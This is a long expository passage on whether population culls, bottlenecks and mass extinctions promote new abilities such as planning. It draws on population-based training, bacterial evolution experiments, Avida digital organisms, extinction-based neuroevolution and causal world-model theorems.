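The nearest thing to a cull in mainstream machine learning is population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its purpose was practical. Training depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step, and finding good ones used to mean starting many runs and throwing most of them away. Population-based training adjusts the settings while the runs are still going:

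1. Many networks train in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters.
2. At intervals, the algorithm compares their scores. In one common version, each network in the bottom 20% gives up its weights and hyperparameters and receives a copy of those of a network picked at random from the top 20%.
3. The algorithm perturbs the copied hyperparameters, for instance by multiplying each of them by 0.8 or 1.2. Training then continues from the copied weights.

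Each round replaces the worst four of 20 networks with copies of top scorers. If four of the networks plan, and planners always score best, the number of planners rises by four each round and reaches 20 after four rounds. In the Price equation, this copying is selection, and everything the networks learn between rounds is transmission.

A copied network has all the skills that the original acquired in training. Ordinary genetic evolution has no equivalent, since a fox cub does not inherit what its mother learned about hunting. The random perturbation applies to the hyperparameters, and new behaviour comes mainly from the gradient learning that follows. If a network learns to plan, its copies can therefore start with the full ability.

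An experimenter could make the cull harsher by replacing more networks or by comparing them more often. Either change could delay the emergence of planning if planning takes time to improve scores. A network might score below its rivals for its first five million steps of learning to plan, and above them from then on. Culling every million steps would probably overwrite this network before planning became useful, but if culls came every ten million steps, it would be among the best by the first one. Severe culls can also eliminate an ability by chance when few networks have it.

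### Where the analogy breaks down

Evolution and reinforcement learning differ most in where new variants come from. A small random mutation to n weights typically has about 1/√n of the effect of a gradient step of the same size, and it is as likely to do harm as good. That fraction is 1% for a beach agent with 10,000 weights and about 0.05% for the 4.4 million weights that Soubki and colleagues trained in their sycophancy test. Evolution therefore needs many deaths to find the few mutations that help much. A harsh episode that helps evolution, for example by clearing out competitors, may have no comparable benefit for a network that never depended on random mutation.

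Gradient learning also has a limitation in reinforcement learning, because it learns only from outputs that the model actually tried. In Soubki and colleagues' tabular test, an action that doesn't appear among the eight samples for a prompt gets no direct reinforcement. An action with a probability of one in 1,000 appears in fewer than 1% of such groups. On average, then, a behaviour that is ten times rarer gets about a tenth of the reinforcement, even if it is just as good. A mutant bacterium, by contrast, multiplies at the same rate, luck aside, whether its type makes up a thousandth or a millionth of the population. The earlier comparison of four steps with 18 assumed that the weights stayed in a fixed ratio, so it fits bacteria better than language models, in which rare behaviour would spread more slowly at first.

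Shared weights complicate this, which can help. When one organism leaves more offspring, its neighbours' genes stay the same. But the "population" in Soubki and colleagues' equation consists of outputs from a single network, so an update that reinforces one output also changes the probabilities of outputs the model has never produced. Training a network to look two moves ahead on one puzzle may make it more likely to look ahead on another. It may equally make the network more sycophantic or verbose, because all of these traits depend on the same weights.

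This also blurs the rule that selection cannot create anything. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the share of planning never starts at exactly zero. Under Soubki and colleagues' accounting, an update that raises a text from practically impossible to common counts as selection. In *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, selection means reweighting variants that the policy already supports, and transmission means moving into new regions of possible sequences. Transmission in this sense is closer to what a biologist would call producing a new variant. Under either convention, finding that selection explains a trait's rise does not settle whether the trait was already present in any practical sense.

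Hardship can also have different effects in evolution and in reinforcement learning. A famine that halves every animal's food may wipe out a population. Halving every reward in a GRPO group has practically no effect, because the method subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Making a task harder does change the update, but it can either strengthen or weaken selection. In a group of eight, a single correct answer is reinforced 2.6 times as strongly as each correct answer would be if half the group succeeded. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of 1% per answer, this happens in 92% of groups.

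Evolution and training can favour different behaviour when the same disaster strikes everyone at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of copied AI agents that all face the same conditions in each generation. If they all take the action that goes unrewarded, the lineage dies out. Suppose that conditions reward boldness 70% of the time and caution 30% of the time, and that each rewarded agent leaves three copies while the others leave none. A lineage that is always bold has the highest possible average, 2.1 copies per agent, but its chance of lasting ten generations is under 3%. A lineage that is 70% bold and 30% cautious averages only 1.74 copies per agent, but it survives any run of conditions as long as it is large enough to contain both kinds, and in the long run it typically grows by a factor of about 1.6 per generation. Natural selection under these conditions favours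 the mixed lineage, whereas training that maximises average reward would teach a network always to be bold.

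## Population bottlenecks

A disaster that kills at random doesn't favour bold or cautious individuals, but it can still change how quickly a population adapts. It can slow adaptation by wiping out rare variants, including useful ones. It can also speed adaptation up, because the survivors have plenty of food and their descendants go through more generations of growth before the population returns to its full size.

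Suppose that a share p of a large population carries a variant and that n members survive at random. The chance that no survivor carries the variant is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the population carries a variant, the variant disappears 61% of the time with 50 survivors, but only 0.7% of the time with 500.

A new mutation is far rarer than 1%, and it may be lost even when millions of cells survive. *Some mathematical tools for the Lenski experiment* (2013) gives an example from a long-running experiment in which Richard Lenski's group dilutes *E. coli* 100-fold every day. About five million cells survive each dilution, but if only ten cells carry a mutation beforehand, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are lost, because each has a 1% chance of surviving and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.9.

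The extra generations of regrowth help the mutations that survive dilution. If a mutation makes cells grow 10% faster, the ratio of carriers to other cells rises by about 7% per day under 2-fold dilution and doubles every day under 1,000-fold dilution.

### Which dilution should be best

Wahl, Gerrish and Saika-Voivod (2002), in *Evaluating the Impact of Population Bottlenecks in Experimental Evolution*, worked out which dilution lets the most beneficial mutations survive. Say that each dilution keeps one cell in D, and that the population then grows back to N cells. A mutation appears t generations after a dilution and makes its carriers grow faster by a fraction s. According to the supplementary information for *The fixation probability of rare mutators* (2009), its chance of surviving in the long run is approximately

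2s ln D / 2ᵗ,

as long as s ln D is small. The ln D is there because a harsher dilution leaves more room to grow, and the 2ᵗ because a mutation that arrives late has few descendants by the time of the next dilution. However, there are also 2ᵗ times as many cells in which a late mutation can occur. The two effects cancel, so successful mutations are equally likely to arise at any moment of the regrowth.

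A larger D also makes the regrowth last longer, which contributes a second factor of ln D, but only N/D cells start each round. If each new cell has a chance μ of carrying a new beneficial mutation, the expected number of successful mutations per round is about

2sμN × (ln D)²/D.

The value of (ln D)²/D is largest when ln D = 2, so the best dilution is e²-fold, or about 7.4-fold. The second column of numbers in the table shows this value for four dilutions.

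| Dilution (D) | Generations per round | (ln D)²/D | Corrected: (ln D)²/(D − 1) | Corrected value per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 8-fold | 3 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.032 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.0048 |

By this formula, 8-fold dilution yields about 11 times as many successful mutations per round as 1,000-fold dilution.

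In 2007, Hubbarde, Wild and Wahl introduced the correction used in the last two columns. Delaney, Letten and Engelstädter built on it in *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation* (2023). The original calculation's sampling method allowed more mutants to leave a bottleneck than had entered it. Fixing this changes D to D − 1 in the denominator, which matters only for mild dilutions and moves the best dilution to about 5-fold.

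Delaney and colleagues also questioned counting successful mutations per dilution, which makes sense if the experimenter's labour is scarce. If time is scarce, dilutions should be as mild and frequent as possible. Per generation, 2-fold dilution yields about 100 times as many successful mutations as 1,000-fold dilution, and the ideal is a population that loses cells continuously and never has a bottleneck. Wahl, in *Three surprising predictions from modeling evolution experiments*, had argued that bottlenecks can speed up adaptation, because a population that stays the same size while every member has two offspring must lose half of those offspring each generation, whereas a population recovering from a bottleneck loses almost none. The corrected formula does not support this argument when the comparison is with a population that always stays at its full size.

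### An experiment with 48 bacterial populations

Izutsu and colleagues tested the prediction using the same ancestral bacteria and food as Lenski's experiment. They set up 12 populations for each of four daily dilutions: 2-fold, 8-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Each population started as an even mixture of two strains that grow equally well but form red or white colonies on a test plate. The mixture stays even until a beneficial mutation spreads in one strain and makes that strain's colour more common. They recorded the first day one colour outnumbered the other by two to one. They left out two populations from each treatment because the founders already carried mutations that affected their growth.

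The results did not fit the 7.4-fold prediction. The harsher the dilution, the sooner the colours diverged, and every difference between treatments was statistically significant. After 150 days, the researchers made the evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor under 100-fold dilution. Bacteria from the 100-fold and 1,000-fold treatments had gained significantly more fitness than those from the 8-fold treatment, with no significant difference between the 100-fold and 1,000-fold treatments. Bacteria from the 100-fold treatment were fitter than those from the 8-fold treatment even when tested under 8-fold dilution.

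Wahl, Gerrish and Saika-Voivod assumed that beneficial mutations are rare. When Izutsu and colleagues simulated this, populations produced an average of one beneficial mutation every 200 days. Most populations had not adapted at all after 1,500 days, and 8-fold dilution gave the best results. But beneficial mutations in Lenski's experiment seem to be about 170,000 times more common, or roughly 850 per day. If the average mutation speeds up growth by 1.2%, the formula gives about eleven successful mutations per day at 8-fold dilution and one per day at 1,000-fold.

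Even one beneficial mutation per day is more than a population can use, because each takes so long to spread. A mutation that speeds up growth by 10% and starts as a single cell just after a dilution needs about 86 days to reach half the population at 8-fold dilution, 34 days at 100-fold and 19 days at 1,000-fold. Meanwhile, other beneficial mutations arise. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so separate lineages cannot combine their mutations, and most die out in competition with the best, a process called clonal interference. Most of the additional mutations that survive a mild dilution are therefore lost, while a harsh dilution lets a good mutation take over in fewer days.

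Harsh dilution made the populations adapt faster at first, but probably not permanently. Over the last 500 days of the 1,500-day simulations, fitness rose by similar amounts at every dilution from 2-fold to 100,000-fold. The best dilution also depended on how beneficial the mutations were. When Izutsu and colleagues made the average benefit ten times larger, dilutions between 8-fold and 32-fold did best.

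The 2-fold treatment also broke the model's assumption that selection favours only faster growth. In the simulations, none of 100 populations at 2-fold dilution showed a colour shift within 150 days, but nine of the ten real populations did. Their bacteria were about 24% fitter than the ancestor under 2-fold dilution and only about 6% fitter under 100-fold dilution, so they had adapted to something specific to the mild treatment. With a single doubling per day, a cell may gain more by starting to grow sooner than by growing faster. Half of the liquid, including the cells' waste products, also carries over from the previous day, compared with 1% in the 100-fold treatment. The researchers meant to change only the severity of the bottleneck, but they also changed which traits were useful.

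Even the harshest treatment left about 500,000 survivors. But if a bottleneck is so small that a single cell founds each new population, selection has almost no variation to act on. Harmful mutations are more common than helpful ones, so they accumulate and fitness falls.

### Bottlenecks under antibiotics

Izutsu's populations could benefit from harsh dilution because they grew back fully every day. In *Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution*, Vogwill, Phillips and colleagues (2016) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in a dose of the antibiotic rifampicin that held its growth to a tenth of the normal rate, and diluted it 200-fold, 600-fold or 2,000-fold each day. Unlike Izutsu's, these populations could not replace the cells that each dilution removed, so they shrank towards extinction unless they evolved faster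 growth.

By the end, 8% of the populations had died out under the weakest bottleneck, 48% under the intermediate one and 86% under the strongest. The strongest bottleneck initially let about 200,000 cells through, not far below the 500,000 in Izutsu's harshest treatment, which sped up adaptation. The ability to recover probably explains the different outcomes, since the numbers of survivors were too similar to explain them.

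The populations that survived the two harsher treatments had also adapted less than those from the weakest treatment. Their bacteria grew significantly more slowly in the antibiotic and carried an average of about 2.5 mutations each, compared with 3.7.

Most of the adapted bacteria had a mutation in one of two genes, *rpoB* or *cpxA*. The *rpoB* mutations were more beneficial and dominated under both the weakest and the strongest bottlenecks, while *cpxA* mutations were more common in between. Vogwill and colleagues explain each extreme differently. Under weak bottlenecks, both kinds of mutant were often present in the same population, and the *rpoB* mutants outcompeted the *cpxA* mutants. Under strong bottlenecks, *cpxA* mutants often grew too slowly to make up for the dilution. Only 26 populations survived the harshest treatment and the other 166 died out, so someone who saw only the survivors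 might wrongly conclude that harshness leads evolution to better solutions.

*Bottlenecks can constrain and channel evolutionary paths* (Gamblin, Gandon and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in a mathematical model with common, weakly beneficial mutations and rare, strongly beneficial ones. The population sizes at the start and end of each round determine which kind appears and which survives the next dilution. An experimenter can therefore steer evolution along different paths just by changing these two sizes.

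Bottlenecks and selection can also interact. Mahrt, Tietze and colleagues (2021), in *Bottleneck size and selection level reproducibly impact evolution of antibiotic resistance*, varied the two separately in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people. At each of 16 transfers, they counted out either 50,000 or 5 million cells. They used two antibiotics, gentamicin and ciprofloxacin, at doses that inhibited growth by 20% or 80%, with eight populations for each combination. The pattern of resistance was the same for both drugs:

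| Cells transferred | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | High resistance | Lower resistance; with ciprofloxacin, only one of eight populations survived |
| 5 million | Lower resistance | High resistance |

Mahrt and colleagues had expected high resistance with a high dose and a weak bottleneck, but were surprised to also find it with a low dose and a strong bottleneck. Their explanation is that a low dose let populations recover after each transfer, which allowed a resistant mutant to spread. When the dose was high and the bottleneck was strong, populations stayed small for longer and produced fewer useful mutations.

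Populations with low resistance could still do well. At either dose, populations with the weak bottleneck produced the most cells. In low doses of gentamicin, mutants with modest resistance outcompeted more resistant ones, so these populations thrived without becoming highly resistant. Overall success would therefore have been a poor measure of resistance, just as a task score can be a poor measure of planning.

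Bottlenecks were more uniformly harmful to persistence, the ability of a few cells in a non-resistant population to survive an antibiotic in a tolerant state. Windels, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic Persistence*, gave *E. coli* a high dose of amikacin for five hours each day, diluted the survivors 10-fold to 500-fold, and let them regrow. In the first round, the mildest dilution passed on about 3,000 living cells and the harshest about 60. Most of the heavily diluted populations died out, compared with about a quarter of the others.

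In the populations that lasted all 18 days, the share of persisters rose between 10-fold and 1,000-fold. It rose more slowly, and to a lower level, under harsher dilution. The most common mutation was in the same group of genes in 77% of the populations with the mildest dilution, but it varied more across populations under harsher dilution.

The additional regrowth after a harsh dilution probably did little for persistence, because the cells were exposed to the antibiotic once a day however many times they divided in between. It may even have worked against persistence, since the evolved bacteria grew less well than their ancestor without the antibiotic, and more growth gave the ancestral type more time to catch up. A bottleneck's second effect, more generations of growth, therefore helps a trait only if the trait is useful during the recovery and not just during the crisis.

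### A single bottleneck, and a choice between traits

In all of these experiments, the bottlenecks were repeated and the organisms reproduced asexually. Bisschop, Blankers and colleagues (2022), in *Population bottleneck has only marginal effect on fitness evolution and its repeatability*, tested a single bottleneck in a sexually reproducing population of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They started from a genetically varied population and either left it alone or bred new populations from 50 or five females. They then put 500 worms from each population on an unfamiliar, poor food and transferred 500 to fresh plates every week for 15 weeks.

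Fitness, measured as the number of worms after a week of growth from an initial 500, increased in every treatment. The average gain was about 15,100 worms without a bottleneck and about 11,500 with either bottleneck, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only five populations per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it makes a large one less likely, even with as few as five founding females. Selection in these worms worked mainly on variation that the founders already had, which sex shuffles into new combinations, whereas bacteria that start out genetically identical depend on new mutations.

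Bottlenecks can also change which abilities a population improves. *Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium whose cells hunt other bacteria together and, when they starve, gather into mounds filled with hardy spores. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, put this species through ten cycles of growth, starvation, germination and hunting, and kept either 1% or 15% of the cells after each cycle. Bacteria from the 1% treatment evolved to grow better and kept their ancestor's ability to form spores, but became worse at hunting and germinating. Those from the 15% treatment mostly became better at hunting and germinating, but produced fewer spores.

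Over the whole life cycle, bacteria from the 15% treatment outcompeted their ancestor, but those from the 1% treatment did not. The 15% populations also retained more variety, including cells that exploited others' cooperation. Kalathera and colleagues doubt that drift had a strong effect, since even the 1% bottleneck passed on about 100,000 cells. Most of their detailed measurements come from three clones of one population per treatment, so how consistently other populations would show this pattern is less certain.

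### Small populations of self-copying programs

In one experiment, very small populations gained new abilities in Avida, a software world of short computer programs that copy themselves. Each program's genome is a loop of instructions from a set of 26, such as "copy an instruction" or "divide". Copying errors can change, remove or add instructions in the offspring. Once the world is full, each new program replaces an existing one at random, regardless of that program's fitness.

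Programs compete for processor time, which they need to run and copy themselves. A program gains more processor time for its offspring by performing logic operations on random binary numbers it receives, such as outputting a 1 wherever both of two inputs have a 1. A program's fitness is how quickly it reproduces, rather than a score someone assigns. Its reproduction speed rises with its share of processor time and falls with the time it needs to copy its genome.

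LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, compared populations of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 programs, with 100 runs at each size. They kept each population at about the same size for 250,000 generations, so the small populations stayed small throughout rather than passing through a bottleneck and recovering. Each run started with a program of 15 instructions, just enough to copy itself. They measured complexity by counting how many of nine rewarded logic operations the fittest program could perform at the end.

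Surviving populations of ten programs ended with a median genome length of 35 instructions, and those of 10,000 ended with 36. Populations of around 50, tested separately, had the shortest genomes. The median number of logic operations gained was four in populations of ten, one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and zero at sizes between ten and 1,000.

Small and large populations lengthened their genomes in different ways. About 80% of insertions into such a short genome are lethal, and most of the others are harmful. In a population of ten, however, drift is strong enough for a slightly harmful insertion to spread to every program, and later mutations can then turn the added instructions into something useful. Selection removes harmful insertions from larger populations, but the largest produce so many mutations that an insertion occasionally helps immediately. Mid-sized populations have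 too little drift to spread harmful insertions and too few mutations to produce the rare helpful ones.

LaBar and Adami tested this explanation by changing how mutations worked. Longer genomes have more places for copying errors, so in one test they held each genome's total mutation rate constant. The smallest populations still gained the most, a median of two operations. In another test, they made deletions nine times as common as insertions. Small populations then lost their advantage, and only the populations of 10,000 gained a median of more than zero operations.

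The reported medians for the smallest populations include only those that survived. Of the 100 populations of ten programs, 47 died out after their growing genomes accumulated too many harmful mutations. If the extinct populations were counted as having gained nothing, the median for all 100 would fall to the level of the least successful survivors.

Small populations take little compute to run. Over 250,000 generations, ten programs produce about 2.5 million offspring, while 10,000 programs produce 2.5 billion. An experimenter who needed only one complex program could therefore run hundreds of tiny populations with the compute needed for a single large one, and accept that half of them would die out. This might not work if the first program already had plenty of spare instructions, because LaBar and Adami expect large populations to evolve new operations faster in that case.

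Populations in machine learning are often closer in size to these small Avida populations than to half a million bacteria. The earlier population-based training example used 20 networks, and the evolution strategy of Dailey and colleagues used 30 copies of a language model. But population-based training keeps the best networks, not a random few, so the two effects of a random bottleneck apply only loosely.

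None of these studies measured cognition. They tracked growth, resistance, persistence, cooperation, genome length and logic operations, none of which requires an organism or program to compare possible futures. To apply the theory to planning, researchers would first have to find out how often variants that plan arise. A random bottleneck will mostly destroy such variants if they are very rare, but it could help the best of them spread faster if they are common and planning is an advantage while the population recovers.

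## Mass extinctions in simulated evolution

A single random cull favours no trait on average. Lehman and Miikkulainen argue that a series of random extinctions can, if each one empties most of a population's niches and the survivors' descendants then compete to refill them. Their argument has five steps:

1. A population spreads into empty niches. Lineages whose offspring often differ from their parents spread fastest, so evolvability rises.
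2. The niches fill up. Varied offspring now have nowhere to go, and evolution stagnates, with evolvability changing only through drift.
3. An extinction kills everything outside a few niches, and no trait predicts which niches will escape.
4. The survivors' descendants spread out again, and the lineages that vary most take the most niches.
5. A lineage that holds many niches is more likely to have a member in one that escapes the next extinction.

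In this argument, selection happens while the survivors refill the empty niches. Suppose an extinction spares five niches, each holding a different lineage, and one lineage refills twice as many niches as each of the others. Its share of the occupied niches grows from a fifth to a third. If the next extinction also spares five niches at random, this lineage has a 54% chance of holding at least two of them. It also has a 13% chance of holding none, in which case the fast-spreading trait is lost until mutation produces it again.

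### A grid of niches

Lehman and Miikkulainen first tested the idea on a grid of 401 by 401 squares, where each square is a niche. An organism in this model has only a position and an evolvability, which is the probability that its offspring moves to a neighbouring square. Every organism has two offspring per generation, but each square holds only a limited number of organisms, and outsiders can't enter a full one. The first organism starts in the centre with an evolvability of 0.025. In each generation, an organism's evolvability has a 0.5% chance of changing, by at most 0.0025 up or down.

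Each extinction wiped out all but five randomly chosen occupied squares. Extinctions came every 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 generations, or at random intervals between 1,000 and 4,000, and a control group had none. There were 50 runs of each kind. Without extinctions, the grid filled up within about 2,000 generations, and average evolvability did not rise significantly after that. With extinctions, it kept rising and ended highest when they were most frequent. In another 20 runs at each level of severity, evolvability rose most when only five squares survived, though milder extinctions also raised it above the control.

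These results show that the argument is coherent, but the model favors it by assuming that moving to an empty square never harms an organism. In a real genome or a neural network, most mutations do some damage.

### Robots in a maze and on two legs

The robot experiments are a harder test because evolvability depends on how a neural network responds to mutation. In one task, a wheeled robot has 400 time steps to reach the far corner of a maze, using sensors that measure its distance from the walls. In the other, a two-legged robot must walk as far as it can in 15 seconds without falling, and it senses only whether each foot is touching the ground. The networks start very simple, and mutations can add units and connections.

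The niches are squares of floor, arranged in a 20-by-20 grid for the maze and a 40-by-40 grid for the walker. Extinctions again spared five occupied squares, and came either every 300, 600 or 900 generations or at random intervals between 300 and 900. There were 60 runs of each kind. A network's evolvability was the number of different squares in which 200 of its random mutants ended up.

By generation 5,000, average evolvability was significantly higher with extinctions than without, at every extinction interval and on both tasks. The number of niches that populations regained within ten generations of an extinction also rose over the course of a run, with a correlation above 0.5 in every condition. In the maze, populations with an extinction every 600 generations eventually filled more niches than the control, despite repeatedly losing all but five.

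The effect on task success was less consistent. Only the 600-generation interval beat the control significantly on both tasks, though the control never significantly beat any of the extinction conditions. At the 300-generation interval, the best walker went almost twice as far as the best walker from the control, but each was the best of 60 runs, so one lucky run could account for much of the difference. Lehman and Miikkulainen suggest that short simulations may need a carefully chosen interval, which an experimenter with a new task would not know in advance.

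Mutation rates could also evolve in these experiments, so some of the gain in evolvability may come from larger or more frequent mutations rather than from networks that are better organised for change.

### Why the search has to reward diversity

*Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015), which again used simulated robots, reports that extinctions increased evolvability in searches that rewarded diversity but not in searches that rewarded progress towards a goal. *Supplemental Figures for "Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events"* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) reports that, in the maze experiments, extinctions raised evolvability under novelty search, which rewards behaviour unlike what has come before, but lowered it under the goal-driven search.

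A related essay, *On the Critical Role of Divergent Selection in Evolvability* (2016), explains why a search for the best score tends not to produce evolvable networks. Any improvement spreads quickly through the population, so variety disappears. Once the population reaches a local peak, where every small change lowers the score, selection favours networks whose offspring stay the same. A robot that has memorised a list of motor commands also scores the same as one that has learned to follow walls if both get equally far, even though the wall-follower has more potential to adapt. Under novelty search, a behaviour stops earning reward once it is familiar, so a lineage has to keep changing.

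Random extinctions worsen the results of a search for the best score. Suppose robots occupy all 400 squares of the maze grid, and the best controller is in one of them. An extinction that spares five squares at random has a 98.75% chance of destroying that controller. This does little harm to a search for diversity, which aims to fill the grid and can do so again from any five squares. A search for the best score has to improve its controllers again, and it doesn't reward lineages for spreading into the empty squares on the way.

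Most reinforcement learning also trains agents to maximize a score. Randomly culling a population of such agents would therefore probably destroy good ones without making the rest more adaptable, unless another part of the training rewarded variety.

### Extinctions in later algorithms

Later researchers have mostly borrowed the idea of extinctions instead of repeating the robot experiments. *Biomaker CA* (2023), a project that simulates artificial ecosystems, cites the 2015 work and recommends extinctions and changing conditions to produce more evolvable agents. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) treats extinctions as an indirect method and describes newer algorithms that select directly for parents with varied offspring. Engineers may therefore be able to get evolvability without extinctions.

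Culls can help a search for the best score if they remove the worst candidates. In *Improving Distributed Neuroevolution Using Island Extinction and Repopulation* (2021), Lyu, Karns and colleagues evolved neural networks to predict flame intensity in a coal-fired power plant and the pitch of an aircraft in flight. They kept ten subpopulations, called islands, of up to ten networks each. After every 1,000 or 2,000 new networks, they erased the worst island and refilled it with copies of the best network found on any island, either unchanged or with two to eight mutations.

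They tried 16 versions of this procedure on each dataset, with 20 repeats of each. Average prediction error was lower than without extinctions in all 32 cases, and the difference was significant in 27. The reductions ranged from 5% to 20% for the power plant and from 14% to 26% for the aircraft. But each extinction removed at most a tenth of the networks, and never the best one. The procedure works like the copying step in population-based training, so its success does not conflict with the finding that random extinctions fail to help a goal-driven search.

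*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) used a similar cull with a language model. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote and revised candidate travel itineraries in four subpopulations, called islands. Every three generations, the method emptied the two islands with the lowest average scores and restocked them with strong candidates from the whole population. It solved 95.6% of the tasks in a travel-planning benchmark, compared with 55.6% for generating up to 800 independent answers until one worked. Restocking worked better when the model picked good candidates that differed from one another than when the algorithm took the top scorers, which again suggests that variety matters after a cull.

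The search in that experiment improves the plans but not the model's ability to plan, since the population consists of itineraries and the model's weights never change. The better plans come from eliciting ability the model already had. The comparison with independent answers doesn't isolate how much emptying the islands contributed.

*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) tested whether trained populations of neural networks could recover from a much larger loss. Each population started with 1,200 members and then lost 97% of them. None of the 54 test populations reached the target of 5,000 within 1,000 steps, despite up to three attempts each, and four died out. The target was demanding, at more than four times the starting size. Average final populations ranged from about 1,600 to 2,400 across the six combinations of training method and network design. The test provides little evidence for or against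 the hypothesis of Lehman and Miikkulainen, which concerns how many extinctions affect a lineage over thousands of generations.

### Sudden culls and long shortages in Avida

The robot extinctions were all sudden and random. *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms* (Yedid, 2007) used the self-copying programs of Avida to compare a sudden cull (the strong pulse described earlier) with a long shortage (the strong press).

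In this version of Avida, the programs form a food chain. The outside supply feeds only the two easiest logic operations, NOT and NAND. Programs that perform these leave by-products that feed harder operations, and so on up to the hardest, EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two inputs match. Resources become scarcer at each level, because programs use three units at one level for every unit of each resource they produce at the next.

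Yedid ran 100 communities through each treatment. They evolved for 100,000 updates before the extinction and had another 100,000 to recover. An update is the time in which an average program carries out 30 instructions. The press lasted 5,000 updates.

The shortage did more damage to the hardest operation than the cull did. Before the press, 87 communities could perform EQU, and only 8 of them still could at the end of it. The pulse killed 99.9% of the programs but eliminated EQU in only 27 communities. Activity at every level also took far longer to return after the press:

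| Operations | Updates to recover after the press | Updates to recover after the pulse |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND (easiest) | 28,450 | 7,650 |
| AND, ORN, OR | 32,200 | 6,900 |
| ANDN, NOR, XOR | 85,150 | 19,950 |
| EQU (hardest) | More than 100,000 | 37,050 |

These times are how long average activity took to return to its level before the extinction. By the end of the recovery period, 64 communities could perform EQU, still well short of 87. Counting types of program would have hidden much of this loss, because the number of types that could coexist returned to its old level even though many communities had nothing at the top of the food chain.

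The press survivors recovered more slowly than the pulse survivors even without crowding. The press had left the world full of programs, while the pulse survivors had empty space to spread into, so Yedid put survivors from 50 communities into empty worlds. The press survivors were still slower to regain activity at all four levels, so the shortage must have changed the programs themselves. Before it, the average program needed 1,356 instructions to copy itself, and afterwards it needed only 282. These fast copiers lacked much of the code from which the harder operations could evolve again.

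Yedid then seeded empty worlds with the fastest-copying programs from before the extinction. At the two lowest levels, these programs began to recover like the pulse survivors but soon slowed to the pace of the press survivors. At the next level, their recovery was about halfway between those of the two groups of survivors. Much of the damage therefore came from which programs the shortage favoured, and some from how those programs evolved during it. Yedid concludes that adapting to the shortage reduced evolvability, here meaning the capacity to regain lost operations. This measure differs from counting where a robot's mutants end up, but this evidence suggests that a long shortage can leave a population less able to evolve complex abilities.

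The pulse did not improve the communities either. When Yedid weighted the coexisting types by their position in the food chain, communities in both extinction treatments ended with lower scores than those that had no extinction. But each community went through only one extinction, and Lehman and Miikkulainen's hypothesis depends on several.

Yedid and colleagues later examined the family trees of these communities and added milder treatments. They checked whether the living programs still had the same most recent common ancestor as before the extinction. A change meant that at least one of the oldest branches of the tree had died out. The ancestor was unchanged at the end in 89 of 100 undisturbed communities, but in only 48 after the strong pulse and 20 after the strong press. After a weaker pulse that killed 99% of the programs, the number was also 89.

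Much of the loss came after the strong press ended. Fifty-two communities still had their old common ancestor then, and more than half of them lost it during the recovery. An experimenter who measured a population only at the end of a harsh episode would miss these later losses.

### From variation to planning

None of these experiments tested for planning. The two-legged robot cannot sense what lies ahead, so it has little information to plan with. The maze robot could in principle plan a route, but a wall-following reflex might also get it to the corner. Lehman and Miikkulainen did not check whether the networks stored routes, or block a corridor to see whether a robot would look for another way.

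The extinctions selected for lineages whose mutants end up in many different places, which is a very different trait from planning. A robot that planned its way to the same corner every time would occupy one square, however well it planned. Its lineage would have an advantage in the next refilling only if its offspring ended up in other squares.

Extinctions could still lead to planning indirectly, since a lineage with more varied offspring might produce a planner sooner. But the planner's descendants would have to become common before an extinction removed them. If they occupied 4 of the 400 squares in the maze, an extinction that spared five squares would eliminate them about 95% of the time. And if the extra variety comes from larger mutations, those mutations would also be more likely to break the planning mechanism the descendants inherit.

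The loss of EQU suggests that a long shortage might remove planning too, if planning is complex and demanding to run. But EQU became purely a disadvantage in the shortage because the resource that rewarded it had largely disappeared, whereas planning might help an animal or agent find the little food that is left.

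## Why a changing world may require a world model

In the simulations of the previous section, random extinctions favoured lineages that vary, and a long shortage favoured programs that copy themselves quickly. An unstable environment might favour something closer to planning. A learned reflex stops working when the world changes, but an agent that knows how the world works could adjust immediately. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that make part of this idea precise.

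### Doing well after every change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. Suppose that rain makes plants grow on a beach, and that plants attract gulls. The model is then

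P(rain, plants, gulls) = P(rain) × P(plants | rain) × P(gulls | plants).

An intervention is a change from outside the model, such as scaring the gulls away. It replaces the factor for gulls and leaves the others unchanged, so the plants are still there. An agent that knew only that gulls and plants occur together might conclude that the food was gone too.

Regret, written δ, is the reward that an agent loses by not acting in the best possible way:

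δ = (expected reward of the best policy) − (expected reward of the agent's policy).

Suppose that an agent's regret is at most δ after every change in a set Σ. Then its policies under those changes determine a causal model whose probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(variable | its causes) − P(variable | its causes)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The model covers everything that influences the reward, although it may leave out weak causal links if regret is above zero. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the best policy depends on the state of the environment. Σ is very large. It contains every way of fixing or altering variables without regard to the values of the others, and every random mixture of such changes.

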